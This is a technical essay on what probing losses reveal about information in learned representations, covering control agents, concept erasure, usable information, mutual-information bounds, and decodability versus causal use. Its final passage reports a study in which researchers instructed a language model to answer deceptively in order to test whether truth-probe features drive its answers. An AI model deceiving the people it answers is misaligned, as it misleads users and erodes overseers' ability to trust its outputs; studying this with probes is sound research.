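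Sun and colleagues also rely on visualisation to check a claim about information in agents that learn a model of their environment. Many such agents train their encoder to reconstruct the image, which raises Barber and Agakov's lower bound on the information that the representation holds about the image. A second loss term penalises information that the representation takes from the current image and that the agent could not have predicted from its previous representation and action. When the background moves on its own, the two terms conflict, because reconstruction requires the representation to encode the new background and the penalty discourages this.

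MInCo, the method of Sun and colleagues, replaces reconstruction with a task that compares two shifted copies of the same image and uses no negatives. Both copies show the same background video, so this task does not train the encoder to favour the controlled body over the background. Sun and colleagues rely on other parts of the training for that, including reward prediction and a loss meant to emphasise what the agent can control. Applying an environment probe and a state probe to encoders trained with and without each of these parts could measure how much each contributes.

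## What follows from a small loss, and what from a large one?

An environment loss well below H(E) shows that the representation holds information about the environment. A loss close to H(E) means either that the representation holds little information about the environment, or that it holds a lot and the probe failed to extract it. The same is true of the state loss, with ln K in place of H(E).

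One probe that succeeds on held-out data is enough to prove that information is present, but proving that it is absent would require showing that every possible probe fails. A probing experiment can therefore prove that an encoder holds information about the state, but not that it has discarded information about the background. This is a problem for researchers who design methods such as CRESP, because they want to show both.

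A small state loss guarantees a minimum number of nats about the state as a whole, but all of that information may concern one part of the state. Suppose an encoder gives the cart's position to within a thousandth of its range and reveals nothing about the pole. With K = 256, the best state loss is about 0.17 nats, so the bound is 5.38 nats, close to the ceiling of 5.55. Showing that the encoder holds the pole's angle requires a separate probe for the angle.

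### A label that a linear probe cannot find

The earlier example of two signs shows how a large loss can mislead. If we write the signs as bits b₁ and b₂, the label is their exclusive-or, which is 0 when the bits are equal (the first video) and 1 when they differ (the second). The representation holds all ln 2 = 0.693 nats of information about the video.

A linear probe computes a score w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + c, which is the log of the odds that the second video is playing. Whatever the weights, the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The average score, m, is therefore the same for both videos. The loss for a score s is ln(1 + eˢ) when the first video is playing and ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) when the second is. Both curves bend upwards, so the average loss is at least

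½ ln(1 + eᵐ) + ½ ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) ≥ ln 2

The best linear probe thus has a loss of 0.693 nats and a bound of zero. On the same representation, a probe with two hidden units can compute max(0, b₁ − b₂) and max(0, b₂ − b₁), which add up to 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal. If it multiplies this sum by 20 and subtracts 10, its loss is about 0.00005 nats and its bound is 0.693 nats.

The result can also depend on whether error is measured by accuracy or by cross-entropy. A linear rule that predicts "equal" only when both bits are 1 is right three times out of four, and by Fano's inequality, 75 per cent accuracy implies at least 0.13 nats of information about the label. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy does not learn this rule, because its loss is lowest when it assigns "equal" a probability of one half for every video.

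A larger probe solves this problem, but there are representations that no practical probe could read. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages. With unlimited computing power, anyone could decrypt them, so they hold as much information about any topic as the original text. But a classifier that sees only the encrypted text would hardly do better than chance.

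### Comparing two encoders

Suppose encoder A has an environment loss of 2.0 nats and encoder B has a loss of 2.6, with 20 balanced videos. The lower bounds are 1.00 and 0.40 nats, and the upper limit is ln 20 = 3.00 for both. Each loss equals H(E) minus the mutual information plus the KL gap, so

I(A) − I(B) = 0.6 + gap(A) − gap(B)

where I(A) and gap(A) are the mutual information and the KL gap for encoder A. If B's gap is more than 0.6 nats larger than A's, B holds more information about the environment despite its higher loss. In the most extreme case, A holds 1.00 nats and B holds all 3.00. The two encoders may also hold exactly the same amount, as in the earlier case of encoders that give every image its own vector.

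The table lists the conclusions that each combination of losses supports. A loss is "large" if it is close to the loss of a probe that ignores the representation.

| Environment loss | State loss | What the losses establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The representation holds information about the state | Whether it also holds the background in a form that the probe missed |
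| Small | Small | The representation holds information about both | How much more it holds about either |
| Small | Large | The representation holds information about the environment | Whether the state is absent or hard to read |
| Large | Large | Nothing about either variable | Whether the encoder lost the information or the probes failed |

When a loss is large, researchers can at least test the probe, for example by training the same kind of probe on an encoder trained to recognise the videos. If the loss is large there too, the fault lies with the probe or its training. If it is small, the probe can work in principle, but it may still miss information in another encoder.

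### Information that survived removal

Attempts to remove information from representations show that such gaps occur in practice. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the writers' race, for which dialect was a proxy. A second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict race from the representation, and the encoder learned to make the adversary fail. Both races were equally common in the data, so guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

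After 50 epochs, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0 per cent, which suggested that the information was gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. Its accuracy was 56.0 per cent, and 59.7 per cent on tweets not used in the adversarial training. For three other combinations of task and attribute, new classifiers reached 57.3 to 63.1 per cent, seven to nine points higher than the adversaries'.

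With 10,000 test tweets, chance would typically move the accuracy by only about half a point, so 56 per cent is clearly above guessing. But by Fano's inequality, that accuracy guarantees only about 0.007 nats of information out of a possible 0.693, and an accuracy of 63.1 per cent guarantees only about 0.035 nats.

The new classifier was no larger than the adversary. It probably did better because the encoder was now fixed, whereas during the adversary's training the encoder was being trained to increase its loss. Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, a heavier penalty for the encoder, and several adversaries at once. With five adversaries, the new classifier's accuracy for race fell to 54.8 per cent, and with ten the network could not learn its main task. None of these changes removed the information completely in every setting.

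This is a harder case than the probing of visual control agents, whose encoders were already frozen when the researchers trained the probes and had not been rewarded for defeating a classifier. But probes can also miss a lot of information in representations from which no one has tried to remove it. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) measured how much information BERT and two similar language models hold about the grammatical structure of English sentences. A deep network estimated the total at 31.2 bits. One probe, which scored pairs of words using two matrices, extracted up to 28.0 bits. A restricted version, which had to use the same matrix twice, extracted at most 23 bits, so it missed 5 bits that the first probe found.

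Later work on concept erasure, which removes a chosen attribute from existing representations, has not settled this question. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, point out that linear erasure methods, even those with proven guarantees, protect only against linear probes. In the exclusive-or example, neither bit is correlated with the label, so a linear method would find nothing to remove. According to Simai and colleagues, nonlinear methods remove more in practice but leave it unclear whether the attribute is gone or just harder to recover. For example, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that probing accuracy fell to near-random levels, which could happen in either case.

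Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that suitable classifiers could still partly recover attributes after several nonlinear erasure methods, even ones that retrain the language model. Their own method reduces a measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC adds up the squared strengths of the relationships that smooth functions of the representation and of the attribute can detect. With a suitable choice of functions, its true value is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. But researchers have to estimate it from a finite sample, where sufficiently complex functions would find apparent patterns even in unrelated data. Akbari and colleagues therefore assume that any dependence is smooth, so the estimate could be low even when a dependence that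 is not smooth remains.

Simai and colleagues prove a stronger result for an encoder whose output is independent of the attribute, provided that a decoder can reconstruct the original representation from that output and the attribute. Such an encoder removes the attribute completely and, if the attribute is independent of everything else in the representation, keeps all the rest. However, training on a finite sample does not guarantee that the output is independent of the attribute, as the theorem assumes. Simai and colleagues check trained encoders with nonlinear probes and tests of dependence on held-out data.

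### Usable information

One response to this problem is to let the loss measure something other than mutual information. Xu and colleagues start by specifying a family V of allowed probes, such as all linear ones. They then define

H_V(E | Z) = the lowest expected loss of any probe in V that receives Z

H_V(E) = the lowest expected loss of any probe in V that receives no input

I_V(Z → E) = H_V(E) − H_V(E | Z)

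The last quantity is the usable information, which is never negative because the family must include probes that ignore their input. For an ordinary classifier with an adjustable constant for each label, H_V(E) is H(E), or ln 20 for 20 balanced videos. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

H_V(E | Z) is the L_best defined earlier, so the family gap no longer counts as an error but as information that the chosen family cannot use. The sample gap and the training gap are still errors, and they usually make the measured loss too high.

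In the exclusive-or example, the linearly usable information is zero, and the information usable by a probe with two hidden units is 0.693 nats. Both figures are correct. Adding a layer to the encoder that computes the exclusive-or would raise the linearly usable information to 0.693 nats, although no layer can increase mutual information. Usable information violates the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage, since networks are often trained to make information easier to use.

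Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) apply this idea in *Conditional probing* to the dispute over whether probes should estimate mutual information, and argue that they should not. If an encoder gave every sentence its own arbitrary whole number, that number would hold as much information about grammar as BERT's representation, yet BERT's representation is far more useful. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information but low usable information. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how a representation encodes a property, and argue that researchers should make that choice for reasons independent of the experiment.

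With this definition, the losses of 2.0 and 2.6 nats mean that A holds about 0.6 nats more usable information about the environment than the other encoder, for the family of probes that produced these losses and provided that the sample and training gaps are small or similar. The ranking may not hold for another family. Suppose one encoder outputs the two bits of the exclusive-or, and another outputs one bit that identifies the video correctly nine times out of ten. For linear probes, the usable information is 0 nats for the two-bit encoder and 0.368 for the one-bit encoder. For probes with two hidden units, the order is reversed, with 0.693 nats for the two-bit encoder and 0.368 for the one-bit encoder.

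Xu and colleagues found a similar dependence in data about people. They trained representations to hide attributes such as age or gender from one family of classifiers, then tried to recover the attributes with another. On three datasets, a family of classifiers usually extracted the least from the representations trained against it. In one case, they trained the representation against a classifier that averages the labels of nearby training examples, weighted by distance, but a two-layer network still ranked a random pair of people with different attributes correctly 85.7 per cent of the time.

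Pimentel and colleagues propose choosing a probe family with the same architecture as the component that reads the representation. In visual control, that component would be the network that turns the representation into an action. Such a probe would estimate how much information about the background this network could extract, which is more relevant to the agent than how much an unlimited observer could extract.

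Hewitt and colleagues also extend the definition to measure what a representation adds to a baseline. They train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the representation, then compare the losses. In ELMo, an earlier language model, the first contextual layer held 0.04 bits more usable information about parts of speech than the second. The difference fell to 0.02 bits when they used the input layer as the baseline for both layers. With the true state as the baseline, the same procedure would measure how much a representation helps predict the environment beyond what the state already provides.

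### Usable information has an upper limit

A large loss can show that there is little usable information, but not that there is little mutual information. As noted earlier, L_best lies on average between the best-fitting probe's training loss and its held-out loss. Suppose a linear probe, trained to convergence without a weight penalty, has a training loss of 2.55 nats and a held-out loss of 2.60. Apart from sampling error, the linearly usable information is then between 0.40 and 0.45 nats. For a probe with several layers, the upper bound is less certain because training may not have found the lowest possible loss.

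Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the sampling error in both directions. If the log of every predicted probability lies between −B and B, then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the usable information differs from its estimate on N independent training examples by at most

4R + 2B × √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

where R measures how easily the probe family can fit random noise. With the same 1 per cent share of a uniform guess as before, B = 7.6. With 10,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, the second term is 0.41 nats. With a million images, it is 0.04. The guarantee is therefore weak for a typical probing experiment, especially once the term for R is added.

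CRESP's high environment loss suggests that its representation holds less background information that a three-layer probe can use, but it doesn't show that the information is gone. The state loss similarly measures how much information the chosen scoring functions can use to pick the true state out of K candidates.

### What an upper bound on mutual information would need

Certifying that an encoder has discarded the background in the strict sense requires an upper bound on I(Z; E), and no method can derive a useful one from samples alone. Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 representations, all different, and finds no relation between them and the videos. The encoder may have ignored the videos, but, as with the simulator's states earlier, the data would look the same if the representations came from a fixed list of ten billion vectors, each assigned at random to one video. In that case,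 the mutual information would be practically ln 20. A real encoder is unlikely to behave this way, but ruling it out requires an assumption, such as smoothness.

An upper bound is available if one knows p(z | e), the probability density of the representations that each video produces. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, prove that

I(Z; E) ≤ average of ln p(z | e) over matching pairs − average of ln p(z | e) over independent pairs

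The mutual information is the average of ln p(z | e) over matching pairs minus the average of ln p(z). Since p(z) is the average of p(z | e) over the environments, and the log of an average is at least the average of the logs, the formula never subtracts too much, so it never underestimates the mutual information. It is exact when Z and E are independent.

For example, suppose the representation is a single number with a Gaussian distribution and standard deviation 1, and its mean is μ for one of two equally likely videos and −μ for the other. The bound is then μ² nats. If μ = 0.1, the bound is 0.01 nats, which would show that almost all of the information is gone. If μ = 1, it is 1.00 nats, which is useless because the information can't exceed the label's entropy of 0.693 nats. The bound is therefore most informative when little information is left, which is the case a researcher would want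 to prove.

Nobody knows p(z | e) for a trained encoder, because it depends on all the images that a video and the agent's movements can produce. Cheng and colleagues replace it with a learned approximation q(z | e) and acknowledge that the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. They prove that it is still one if q, combined with the true frequencies of the environments, is at least as close in KL divergence to the true joint distribution of Z and E as to the distribution in which Z and E are independent. If this condition fails, the error is still small as long as q is close to p, but checking either condition would require knowing p.

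Their simulations with 20-dimensional Gaussian vectors used Gaussian distributions with independent dimensions for q. This choice suits such data, and the estimates were mostly above the true value, as intended. The same choice fails in the exclusive-or example because both bits average one half and vary by the same amount in each of the two videos, so the best-fitting q is identical for both videos. The two averages in the formula are then equal, and the supposed upper bound is zero, below the true value of 0.693 nats. A learned upper bound can therefore miss the same information as a linear probe.

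Some encoders add noise of a known distribution to their output, so p(z | o) is known for each image o. Cheng and colleagues describe an older bound for this case, by Alemi and colleagues (2016):

I(Z; O) ≤ average of KL(p(z | o) ‖ r(z))

where r is any fixed distribution. Since the environment affects Z only through the image, this is also a valid upper bound on I(Z; E). But it counts everything that Z holds about the image, including the state. If the representation holds 10 nats about the state, the bound is at least 10 nats, well above the ln 20 = 3.00 that is certain anyway.

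Removing the information before the encoder receives the image makes its absence easier to guarantee. If the simulator draws the cart and pole on a plain background, and the states have the same distribution in every environment, I(O; E) is zero. By the data-processing inequality, I(Z; E) is then also zero for any encoder.

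## Do the environment label and the true state stand for what is irrelevant and relevant?

Yang and colleagues call the environment label "explicitly task-irrelevant" and treat the simulator's state as the part of the image that the agent needs. If both descriptions were right, exact values of I(Z; E) and I(Z; S) would be enough to judge an encoder. But an encoder's output can contain information about the label without containing any about the background, and it can record every movement of the background without containing any information about the label.

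### A label that the state gives away

Suppose two videos are equally common and the state is a single bit, 1 if the pole is upright and 0 if it has fallen. The agent keeps the pole upright 90 per cent of the time in front of the first video and 10 per cent of the time in front of the second. An encoder outputs this bit and nothing else, so Z = S. Its representation holds nothing of the background, but a probe can name the video correctly nine times out of ten. The probe's best possible loss is 0.325 nats, and

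I(Z; E) = ln 2 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats

With 20 videos, ten of each kind, the information is the same, and this encoder's environment loss could be as low as 2.63 nats. An encoder that outputs random numbers would have a loss of 2.996 nats, so losing the pole would count as an improvement if we judged by the environment loss alone.

In the block model, the physics is the same in every environment, so such differences must come from how episodes start or how the agent behaves. Yang and colleagues assume that the visual factor is independent of the state and the action. An agent that reacts to traffic in the background video breaks this assumption, because its actions and the states they lead to then depend on the video. The assumption is therefore least safe for agents influenced by the background, which are the ones researchers most want to detect.

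In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) point out that learning itself creates correlations. For example, as an agent improves, its position becomes correlated with its goal's position. They also built control tasks in which colour is correlated with the shape of the body. In their cartpole task, one colour usually comes with a narrow cart and a long pole, and another with a wide cart and a short pole. The colour doesn't matter for control, but the length of the pole does, so a label that separated these two environments would stand for something relevant.

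If Yang and colleagues tested all their encoders on the same episodes, this problem can't explain CRESP's high environment loss, because it would mainly have lowered the loss for encoders that, like CRESP, reveal the state well.

### What the representation adds to the state

The remedy is to measure how much the representation adds for somebody who already knows the state:

I(Z; E | S) = H(E | S) − H(E | S, Z)

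In the one-bit example, the state leaves 0.325 nats of uncertainty about the video. The representation is a copy of the state, so it removes none of that uncertainty, and I(Z; E | S) is zero.

Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, can estimate this quantity with the true state as the baseline. The estimate is the loss of a probe that receives only the state minus the loss of a probe that also receives the representation. The first probe receives a constant, such as a vector of zeros, in place of the representation so that both probes can have the same architecture.

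The second probe must receive both the state and the representation. Suppose an encoder ignores the pole and outputs one feature of the background that identifies the video correctly 90% of the time. A probe that receives only this feature has a loss of 0.325 nats, the same as a probe that receives only the state, so subtracting one loss from the other would give zero. But the feature and the state are independent given the video, and a probe that receives both can reach a loss of 0.179 nats. The conditional information is therefore 0.325 − 0.179 = 0.146 nats, and all of it comes from the background.

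Conditioning on the state can also reveal information that an ordinary environment probe would miss. Suppose one video is brighter on the left and the other on the right, and the pole leans left half of the time in front of each. An encoder outputs only whether the pole leans towards the brighter side. This bit is 1 half of the time with either video, so I(Z; E) is zero. The bit alone also holds no information about the state, but together with the pole's direction it identifies the video exactly, so I(Z; E | S) is 0.693 nats.

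The price is that the estimate is no longer a lower bound. Each loss exceeds its conditional entropy by a KL gap, so

difference in loss = I(Z; E | S) + gap(S) − gap(S, Z)

where gap(S) belongs to the probe that receives only the state. In the ordinary bound, the experimenter knows H(E) exactly, and the only gap lowers the estimate. Here H(E | S) is unknown, and a poor probe for it raises the estimate.

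For example, suppose the pole leans only slightly in front of the first video and a lot in front of the second, to the left and right equally often. The encoder outputs the size of the angle but not its sign. A linear probe that receives the signed angle does no better than guessing, because a large lean can have either sign, so its loss is 0.693 nats. When the probe also receives the representation, the loss can be close to zero. The difference between the two losses suggests that the representation has 0.69 nats of information about the environment beyond the state, but the encoder computed its output from the state alone, so the true value is zero. The 0.69 would be correct as a measure of the information that linear probes can use. The probe that receives only the state therefore needs at least as much care as the one that also receives the representation.

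*CCMI* (2019) also writes conditional mutual information as a difference, and estimates each term with a classifier trained to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. Dunion and colleagues describe a later method that avoids the subtraction. It shuffles only among samples whose conditioning variables are nearly equal, and trains a single classifier to distinguish the shuffled samples from the real ones. In a probing experiment, this would mean swapping representations between images with the pole in almost the same position. The positions would not match exactly, so this estimate would also be approximate.

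A simulator offers a cleaner solution. Researchers can record stretches of movement and draw each of them in front of all 20 backgrounds. Every state is then equally common in every environment, so H(E | S) is exactly ln 20, and the loss of a probe that receives both the state and the representation gives a true lower bound again:

I(Z; E | S) ≥ ln 20 − L

Dunion and colleagues train encoders to reduce the conditional mutual information between each number in the representation and the others, which is the information they still share once certain other variables are known. Removing all shared information would not work when colour and shape are correlated, because an encoder could not then represent both accurately in separate numbers. The true state is normally unavailable in training, so they condition on the number's previous value and the last action. In theory the whole history is necessary,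 but they found that one step worked well. When they reversed the correlation between colour and shape after training, returns were on average 77 per cent higher with their method than with the same learning algorithm alone.

### Background that has no label

A label that identifies which of 20 videos is playing in the background can account for at most ln 20 = 2.996 nats of information, but a moving background holds far more. If each video has 1,000 different frames and all 20,000 frames are equally likely, the background holds ln 20,000 = 9.90 nats, and the label accounts for less than a third of that.

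An encoder can also keep part of the remainder without keeping any of the label. Suppose the camera in every video swings back and forth over a street, spending equal time in each of 100 directions, and the encoder records the direction. The representation then holds ln 100 = 4.61 nats about the background. Knowing the direction doesn't help predict the label, so the environment loss can't be below ln 20, the value for an encoder that ignores the background.

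The environment label would be a poor stand-in for irrelevant information in the second series of generalisation tests by Yang and colleagues. There, the colour of the controlled body drifts at random during an episode, and the environments differ only in how fast it drifts. The standard deviation of each change is 0.1 or 0.2 in the two training environments and 0.5 in the test environment. A few consecutive frames show the current colour but give only a rough idea of the speed, so an encoder could record the colour precisely and a probe could still do poorly at identifying the environment. Yang and colleagues applied their probes only to agents trained with background videos, where the label identifies more of what is irrelevant.

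The block model makes it possible to state exactly what the label leaves out. Since information about the image is information about the state and the visual factor together, the chain rule splits it into two parts:

I(Z; O) = I(Z; S) + I(Z; X | S)

The label adds nothing once the image is known, so the second part splits again:

I(Z; X | S) = I(Z; E | S) + I(Z; X | S, E)

The last term is the information about the background that does not help identify the environment. If the state is independent of the background, then for the encoder that records the camera's direction, I(Z; E | S) is zero and the last term is 4.61 nats. With continuous states, the totals may be infinite unless researchers add noise to the representation.

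The order of the split matters when the state and the background are correlated. In the example with one bit, the representation holds 0.693 nats of information about the image, and the formula assigns all of it to the state. Starting with the background instead would assign 0.368 nats to the background and 0.325 to the state. Assigning shared information to the state seems the better convention, because an encoder that never uses the background can also hold that information.

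A probe can measure more than the label if its target is the background itself. An InfoNCE probe would receive a representation and pick out the matching background from K frames drawn at random from all the videos. If the states are independent of the frames, ln K minus the probe's loss is a lower bound on I(Z; X | S). This bound cannot exceed ln K, which is 8.32 nats for K = 4,096, compared with the 2.996 nats that a label allows.

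### Parts of the state that earn no reward

The state loss has a similar problem, since the simulator records things that the task may not require. Yang and colleagues themselves define relevance by rewards. Two observations are equivalent for the task if, for every sequence of actions, both lead to the same distribution of rewards. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on its running speed, and the track is the same everywhere. The distance the robot has already covered is part of the state, but it does not affect future rewards.

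If speed and distance are independent and evenly spread, an encoder that gives both to within a tenth of their ranges holds 4.61 nats about the state. One that gives only the speed, to the same precision, holds 2.30 nats. With 256 candidates, their best possible state losses are 1.16 and 3.26 nats. The second encoder looks much worse by this measure, although it has discarded only the distance, which the task doesn't use.

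This error would raise the state loss of encoders trained on rewards, so it can't explain CRESP's low state loss. But it makes a high state loss weak evidence against an encoder unless researchers also probe each coordinate separately and know which ones matter.

### Enough information for control

In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) define a representation as sufficient if any two states it fails to distinguish have the same optimal Q-values, meaning that each action leads to the same expected return from both states if the agent acts optimally afterwards. If the two states share only the same best action, an agent may fail to learn the best policy even though the representation could express it, as Li and colleagues proved in 2006.

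Rakelly and colleagues examined three objectives for training encoders, each maximising a mutual information. Let A be the action and Z′ the representation at the next step.

- Forward information, I(Z′; Z, A), measures how well the current representation and the action together predict the next representation.
- State-only information, I(Z′; Z), leaves out the action.
- Inverse information, I(A; Z′ | Z), measures how much the next representation reveals about the action, given the current one.

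Maximising forward information provably always gives a sufficient representation if rewards depend only on the state. This is not true of the other two objectives, which both have counterexamples.

Rakelly (2022) illustrates the problem with inverse information in a shorter article, *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?* A car approaches a traffic light and can stop or go. The car's positions before and after show which it did, so the encoder can drop the colour of the light without lowering the objective. But without the colour, the agent can't determine which action will earn the reward. Requiring the representation to predict the immediate reward doesn't help, because the reward before the decision is the same at red and green lights. The reward sequences of Yang and colleagues would distinguish the two, since going leads to different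 rewards at red and green.

The counterexample for state-only information has four states. Two of them have the same possible successors, and an agent that acts at random reaches each equally often. Knowing which of the two states the agent is in therefore doesn't help to predict the next state, so an encoder can merge them. Suppose these two states lead only to the other two, which lead back to them, and all four are equally common. Merging lowers the entropy of Z′ from 1.39 to 1.04 nats, but it also lowers the remaining uncertainty about Z′ from 0.69 to 0.35, so the objective, which is their difference, stays at 0.69. But the agent needs a different action in each of the merged states to reach the reward. In each counterexample, Rakelly and colleagues' agent earned half of the optimal return with the merged representation.

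They also tested the objectives on a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 transitions from a random policy, froze them, and trained agents on the representations. With inverse information, the agents learned more slowly and ended with lower returns, and a decoder could not recover the fruit's position well. The agent can't control the fruit, so an encoder can maximize inverse information without representing the fruit's position. In a second version, the paddle has a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit, and a single action determines whether the gripper is open. With state-only information, predictions of the gripper's state were about as good as chance. Forward information worked in both versions.

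The overall state loss could easily be low even when the representation lacks the gripper's state, which is only one bit, or at most 0.693 nats. Rakelly and colleagues found something similar when they trained networks to predict the optimal Q-values directly. The average error was about the same for sufficient and insufficient representations, but the resulting policies differed in quality. They suspect that small errors in a few states explain why.

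The result also suggests another explanation for the probing experiments on CRESP. The contrastive task that Wang and colleagues used for TDP leaves out the actions, so it is a state-only objective. TDP's state loss may therefore be higher because the objective did not require the encoder to keep some information about the state, rather than because the background interfered. The effect may be small, because TDP's encoder also learns from the critic, and a joint's position at one moment is a good predictor of its position shortly afterwards.

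A sufficient representation can still contain irrelevant information. The original image is sufficient for any task, and forward information rewards an encoder for keeping everything predictable, relevant or not. In some of their tests, Rakelly and colleagues put ten coloured circles behind the game. When they drew new circles at random in every frame, the encoder could discard them because they did not help predict the next frame. An environment label would have been useless here, because there was only one environment. When the circles instead bounced around the screen, they were predictable. Forward information still worked, but Rakelly and colleagues expect that an encoder of limited size might use its capacity on a more complex moving background and represent the fruit poorly.

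### Other definitions of irrelevant content

*Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, by Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), gives a definition that works for any target Y. A representation is sufficient for Y if I(O; Y | Z) = 0, so that the image adds nothing about Y once the representation is known. Whatever else the representation holds about the image is superfluous:

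I(Z; O) = I(Z; Y) + I(Z; O | Y)

With the true state as Y, the superfluous information is I(Z; X | S), the same as in the block model.

When there is no target to train on, Federici and colleagues use two views of the same thing and treat whatever the views don't share as superfluous. This loses no information about the target if each view alone contains as much of it as both together. Two images of the same pole in front of unrelated videos would meet this condition and share only the state. Two shifted copies of one image, like those in MInCo, would also share the background, so the background would not be treated as superfluous.

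Other recent work replaces the state with a different target. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Layer Mystery of VLA*, study vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written command. They use an expert's action as Y, so anything that does not help predict this action counts as noise. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, define relevance by what the agent can influence, without any reward. They object to reward-based representations because they may drop features that another task needs.

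These definitions conflict even in simple cases. The table applies them to a car whose reward depends on obeying traffic lights, assuming that the simulator's state includes both features and that the light does not affect where the car can go.

| Basis of the definition | Colour of the light | Distance already driven |
|---|---|---|
| True state | Relevant | Relevant |
| Future rewards | Relevant | Irrelevant |
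| Expert's action | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Agent's influence | Probably irrelevant | Relevant |

Liu and colleagues tested whether information about the expert's action is a useful measure in practice. They took three pretrained models and two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, trained a robot policy on each layer of each frozen model, and recorded its success rate. They also trained an InfoNCE probe on each layer to match representations with actions, and used ln K − L as the information estimate. The rank correlation between this estimate and the success rate was between 0.82 and 0.94 on one set of tasks, and 0.82, 0.72 and 0.36 for the three models on the other. Choosing the layer with the highest estimate gave a success rate that was on average 3.71 percentage points below the best layer's. The gap was 17.89 points when they always chose the deepest layer, and 3.28 when they always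 used layer 16, which they could identify only with hindsight.

The experiment did not include an estimate of the superfluous information, so it supports the expert's action as a target but does not show that noise in a layer does harm. The estimates also cannot be tracking mutual information itself, because they rose over some layers and mutual information cannot increase with depth. Liu and colleagues suggest that training the probe and training the policy share imperfections, and acknowledge that their theory does not cover how easily a network can decode the information. If some later layers make the action easier to decode, both the probe and the policy would benefit.

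## Does the network use what the probe finds?

An agent may not use everything in its representation when it computes an action. Suppose an encoder outputs the pole's angle and the index of the background video, and the policy head (the layers that turn the representation into an action) gives the index a weight of zero. An environment probe could reach a loss close to zero, which would show that the representation holds nearly all of the 2.996 nats, but changing the video would never change the action.

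The network may also use information that a probe barely finds. For example, if the encoder stores the video's brightness as a tiny number, a probe might hardly detect it, even though the policy head multiplies that number by a large weight.

The data-processing inequality rules out only one case. The policy head computes the action A from Z alone, so

I(A; X | S) ≤ I(Z; X | S)

If the representation holds no information about the background beyond what the state reveals, the background cannot affect the action in a given state. Otherwise, the action may or may not depend on that extra information. Researchers call information decodable when a probe can recover it from the representation, and causal when changing it changes the network's output.

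### Recent comparisons

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared what a probe can decode from a vision transformer with what the network uses. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each patch. It computes its answer from one extra token. Huang and Chang trained the network to count up to ten black shapes on a grid. To test what it used, they applied activation patching. They ran the network on two images, copied a token from the first run into the second at a chosen layer, and checked whether the count changed.

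In the middle layers, copying a single shape's token from an image with two shapes into an image with one shape changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, even though probes predicted the count poorly from such tokens. In the final layers, a linear probe could predict the count from one of these tokens with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying them no longer changed the answer.

Part of this mismatch arises because the answer comes from the extra token, so nothing the other tokens hold after the last exchange between tokens can affect it. The probe also had to predict the exact count, while a copied token only had to move the answer up or down. When Huang and Chang copied a token from an image with three shapes into one with a single shape, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3.

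In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in the robot policy π0.5, a vision-language-action model. A linear probe on an early layer predicted how much of a task remained, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). They then shifted the representation along the probe's direction until the probe's output matched a moment one fifth of the task later. Probes on later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not come close to those from that later moment.

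Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress is decodable but not steerable. But they tested only one probe direction in one layer, and that probe probably did not track progress on the instructed task. Its output hardly changed when the instruction named a different object, so it seems to have relied on the image alone. In addition, the image still showed the arm in its old position, so even a policy that used progress might not produce an action suited to a later position.

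Some agents clearly use what probes find. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent for box-pushing puzzles whose representation contains plans for where the agent and the boxes will go. Interventions based on trained probes made the agent carry out a different plan in 56 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer and the kind of plan. With randomly initialised probes, the rate was 4 to 34 per cent.

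*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports that shifting the representation in a learned simulator of the game Breakout along probe directions changed the simulator's predictions, and that the size of the change correlated with the size of the shift at 0.96 or higher. This correlation is weaker evidence without a comparison with random probes, because a larger shift in almost any direction would disturb the output more.

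Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked in *Decodability is Not Causality* whether the parts of a language model's representation that matter most to a probe also matter to the model. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and studied a linear probe for the truth of factual statements. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, split the model's representation into 16,384 possible features. They ranked these features by their alignment with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in each affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

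Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13 per cent of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing 16 random ones changed 1 per cent. The 13 per cent figure is partly due to selection, since the researchers chose those features for their influence on the answer. The 6 per cent figure is more informative. Features central to the probe had some effect on the answer, but removing them mostly changed the probe's output.

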